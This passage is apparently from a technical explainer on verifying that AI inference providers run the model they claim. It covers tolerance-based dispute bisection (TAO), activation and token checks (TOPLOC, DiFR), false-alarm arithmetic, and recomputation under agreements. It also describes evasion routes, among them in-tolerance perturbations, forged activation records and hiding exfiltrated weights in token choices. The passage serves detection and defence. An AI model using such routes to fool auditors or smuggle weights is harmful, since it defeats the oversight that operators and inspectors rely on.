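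For language models, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times narrower than the theoretical ones. To see whether a dishonest provider could exploit the tolerances, the team searched for small changes to the intermediate values that would stay within tolerance but change the model's answer. The table gives the highest success rate among five groups of targets, which ranged from easy to hard.

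| Model | Worst-case bound | Statistical bound | Measured tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (language) | 58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 12.6% | 2.4% | 0% |

The measured tolerances also caused no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%.

All of these tests used FP32 with TF32 switched off. TAO's theoretical bounds assume arithmetic that follows IEEE 754, so they don't automatically apply to BF16 models on matrix units. The measured tolerances could be recalibrated for such models, but they would probably be wider and let a dishonest provider alter results by larger amounts without being detected.

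### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

With TAO, a provider publishes each result together with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Anyone who recomputes the result and finds a difference outside the tolerance can challenge it. The two sides then look for the operation where the difference arose:

1. The provider divides the network into consecutive parts and publishes hashes of the values that enter and leave each part.
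2. The challenger recomputes the parts and names the first one whose output is outside the measured tolerance. This means that both sides accept its inputs.
3. The provider divides that part again, and the process continues until a single operation remains.

If each round halves the number of remaining operations, narrowing 2,000 operations to one takes 11 rounds, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The provider loses if the result of that operation is outside the theoretical bound. Otherwise, a committee recomputes the operation and votes, using the narrower measured tolerance. This requires an honest majority on the committee, but its members never have to run the whole model.

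In a dispute, the challenger does between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much arithmetic as running the model once. Both sides pay a deposit beforehand, and the loser forfeits money. The penalty has to make cheating unprofitable even though most results go unchecked. If cheating saves a dollar per job and 5% of cheats are caught, the penalty must be more than 20 dollars.

### Comparing internal values

Providers can also record a few of the network's internal values for the auditor to compare. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest values from the last layer once every 32 tokens. Large values are more stable because small ones often result from large numbers that nearly cancel. In 2,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent matched for 99.2% of the 64 largest values but only 91.5% of all values. TOPLOC encodes the 128 values and their positions in 258 bytes, whereas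 storing all the values for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

As in LLM-42's replay, the auditor runs the model on the finished text, which is faster than generating it. For BF16, TOPLOC accepts the record if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the other values differ by a mean of at most 10 units in the last digit and a median of at most 8. Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision in their tests, with no false alarms.

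Karvonen and colleagues found that these fixed thresholds miss smaller changes such as quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits). The thresholds are generous, since 10 units in the last digit of a BF16 number amount to between 4% and 8% of its value. Their method, Activation-DiFR, uses random projection to compress all the values of the last layer into a few numbers, then measures the distance between the provider's numbers and the auditor's. It needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

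Neither method shows that the model generated the text. A provider could write any answer, run the correct model on it and submit the resulting values, which would pass the test.

### Comparing tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, checks the provider's choice of tokens and needs no extra data from the provider. The auditor feeds the provider's answer into the model and computes which token should have come next at each position. Each computation uses the provider's preceding text, so one mismatch doesn't cause others. It would if the auditor generated a new answer. With random sampling, both sides use the same seed, so they add the same random numbers to the model's token scores.

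At each position, Token-DiFR measures how far the provider's token scores below the auditor's best token. Rounding is a plausible explanation for choosing a token that scores 12.30 when the best scores 12.31, but not for choosing one that scores 7. The method caps very large gaps and averages the results over many tokens.

The simplest version only counts mismatches. Suppose that an honest provider's tokens differ from the auditor's at 0.1% of positions, and those of an altered model at 1%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that mismatches are independent. If the mismatch rate is p, the probability of exactly k mismatches in n tokens is

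C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. Adding up these probabilities gives the error rates for any limit the auditor might set.

| Tokens checked | Mismatches that trigger an alarm | Honest providers accused | Altered models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 or more | 9.5% | 36.6% |
| 300 | 2 or more | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| 1,000 | 4 or more | 1.9% | 1.0% |
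| 1,000 | 5 or more | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| 3,000 | 12 or more | 0.007% | 0.006% |

For a fixed number of tokens, a higher limit reduces false alarms but misses more altered models. Checking more tokens reduces both errors.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem if cheating is rare. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each and flags any answer with five or more mismatches. If ten of the answers come from an altered model, the auditor will catch nearly all ten, but will also flag about 36 answers from the unaltered model.

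Mismatches probably cluster in texts with many close decisions, so 3,000 tokens from a single answer contain less information than the table assumes. The auditor should take the tokens from many prompts. A wrong estimate of the mismatch rate among honest providers is a more serious problem. If honest providers with another GPU type actually have a mismatch rate of 1%, the test with 3,000 tokens will accuse almost all of them, and checking more tokens makes this worse.

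### Measured mismatch and detection rates

Real mismatch rates are closer together than those in the example. The next table gives the percentage of tokens that matched when Karvonen and colleagues replayed every answer with vLLM in BF16 on an H200 GPU.

| How the provider ran the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same GPU type and software | 99 | 100 |
| A100 instead of H200 | 99 | 97 |
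| Hugging Face Transformers instead of vLLM | 99 | 95 |
| Stored attention values in 8 bits | 97 | 96 |
| Parameters in 4 bits | 92 | 93 |
| Wrong random seed | 76 | 85 |

For the Qwen model, an honest run with different software matched less often than a run with compressed attention values. So an auditor who accepts both programs can't detect that compression by counting mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs of this model out of their main results for a similar reason. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, and its larger differences are consistent with the warning by Zhang and colleagues that rounding can send a token to different experts.

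Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by the AUC, the probability that a random sample from the altered model looks more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They also calculate a stricter version, on the same scale, that considers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The table gives both versions for Token-DiFR and the Qwen model, with honest runs from several vLLM set-ups.

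| Tokens | 4-bit parameters, AUC | 4-bit parameters, strict AUC | 8-bit attention values, AUC | 8-bit attention values, strict AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's abstract reports an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens for detecting 4-bit parameters, but an auditor who must avoid false alarms should plan for closer to 1,000 tokens. Activation-DiFR reached a strict AUC of 0.985 with only two tokens. Token-DiFR failed to detect a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in the Qwen model, even with 10,000 tokens, but succeeded when the auditor used the same GPU type and software as the provider.

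The team also tested five public providers of Llama-3.1-8B, using greedy decoding and about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the BF16 reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to an 8-bit version, as advertised. Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but both used an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't prove that a provider has compressed the model.

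### What a match proves

A bit-for-bit match shows that the stated model and settings produce the stated output from the stated input. It is not evidence that the model is safe or that the test measures what it is meant to measure. If an evaluator used the wrong chat template, a replay with that template would reproduce the wrong score exactly.

A match within a tolerance can't rule out changes as small as the differences the auditor accepts. It also covers only the requests the auditor repeated. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could use the correct model for greedy decoding, which is easy to check, and a cheaper one for everything else. Checking ordinary requests requires the provider's random seeds and sampling code. All of these methods also require the model's parameters, so customers of a closed model can't use them without the developer's cooperation.

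### Recomputing samples under an agreement

Companies or governments that agree to limit their use of AI could check each other in the same way. Each party would record its computations and publish a hash of every record, and an inspector would later choose some records at random and repeat the computations. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

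*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a working system of this kind, although its purpose is to train a model on computers whose owners don't have to trust each other. These computers generate answers and submit TOPLOC records, which other machines can check up to 100 times as fast as the answers were generated. The checkers can save more time by testing only a random sample, which the owners don't know in advance. The system rewards owners for valid work and penalizes them for invalid work.

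Recomputation could also help detect an intruder smuggling a model's parameters out of a data centre by hiding them in the choice of output tokens, a problem that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses. According to Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens typically match when both sides use the same seed, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. If the intruder could choose freely among three tokens at 2% of positions, each token would carry about 0.03 bits on average. Sending eight billion 16-bit parameters would then take about four trillion tokens.

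Both sides of an agreement would have to settle beforehand how large a numerical difference to accept as honest. The inspector should measure honest differences on trusted machines, because a party that supplies its own measurements could use unusually noisy software to justify a wide tolerance. If the two sides can agree on fixed-order kernels, they don't need a tolerance. In either case, the inspector can recompute only the work that appears in the records. Finding unrecorded computations requires other evidence, such as how many chips the party owns and how much electricity they use.
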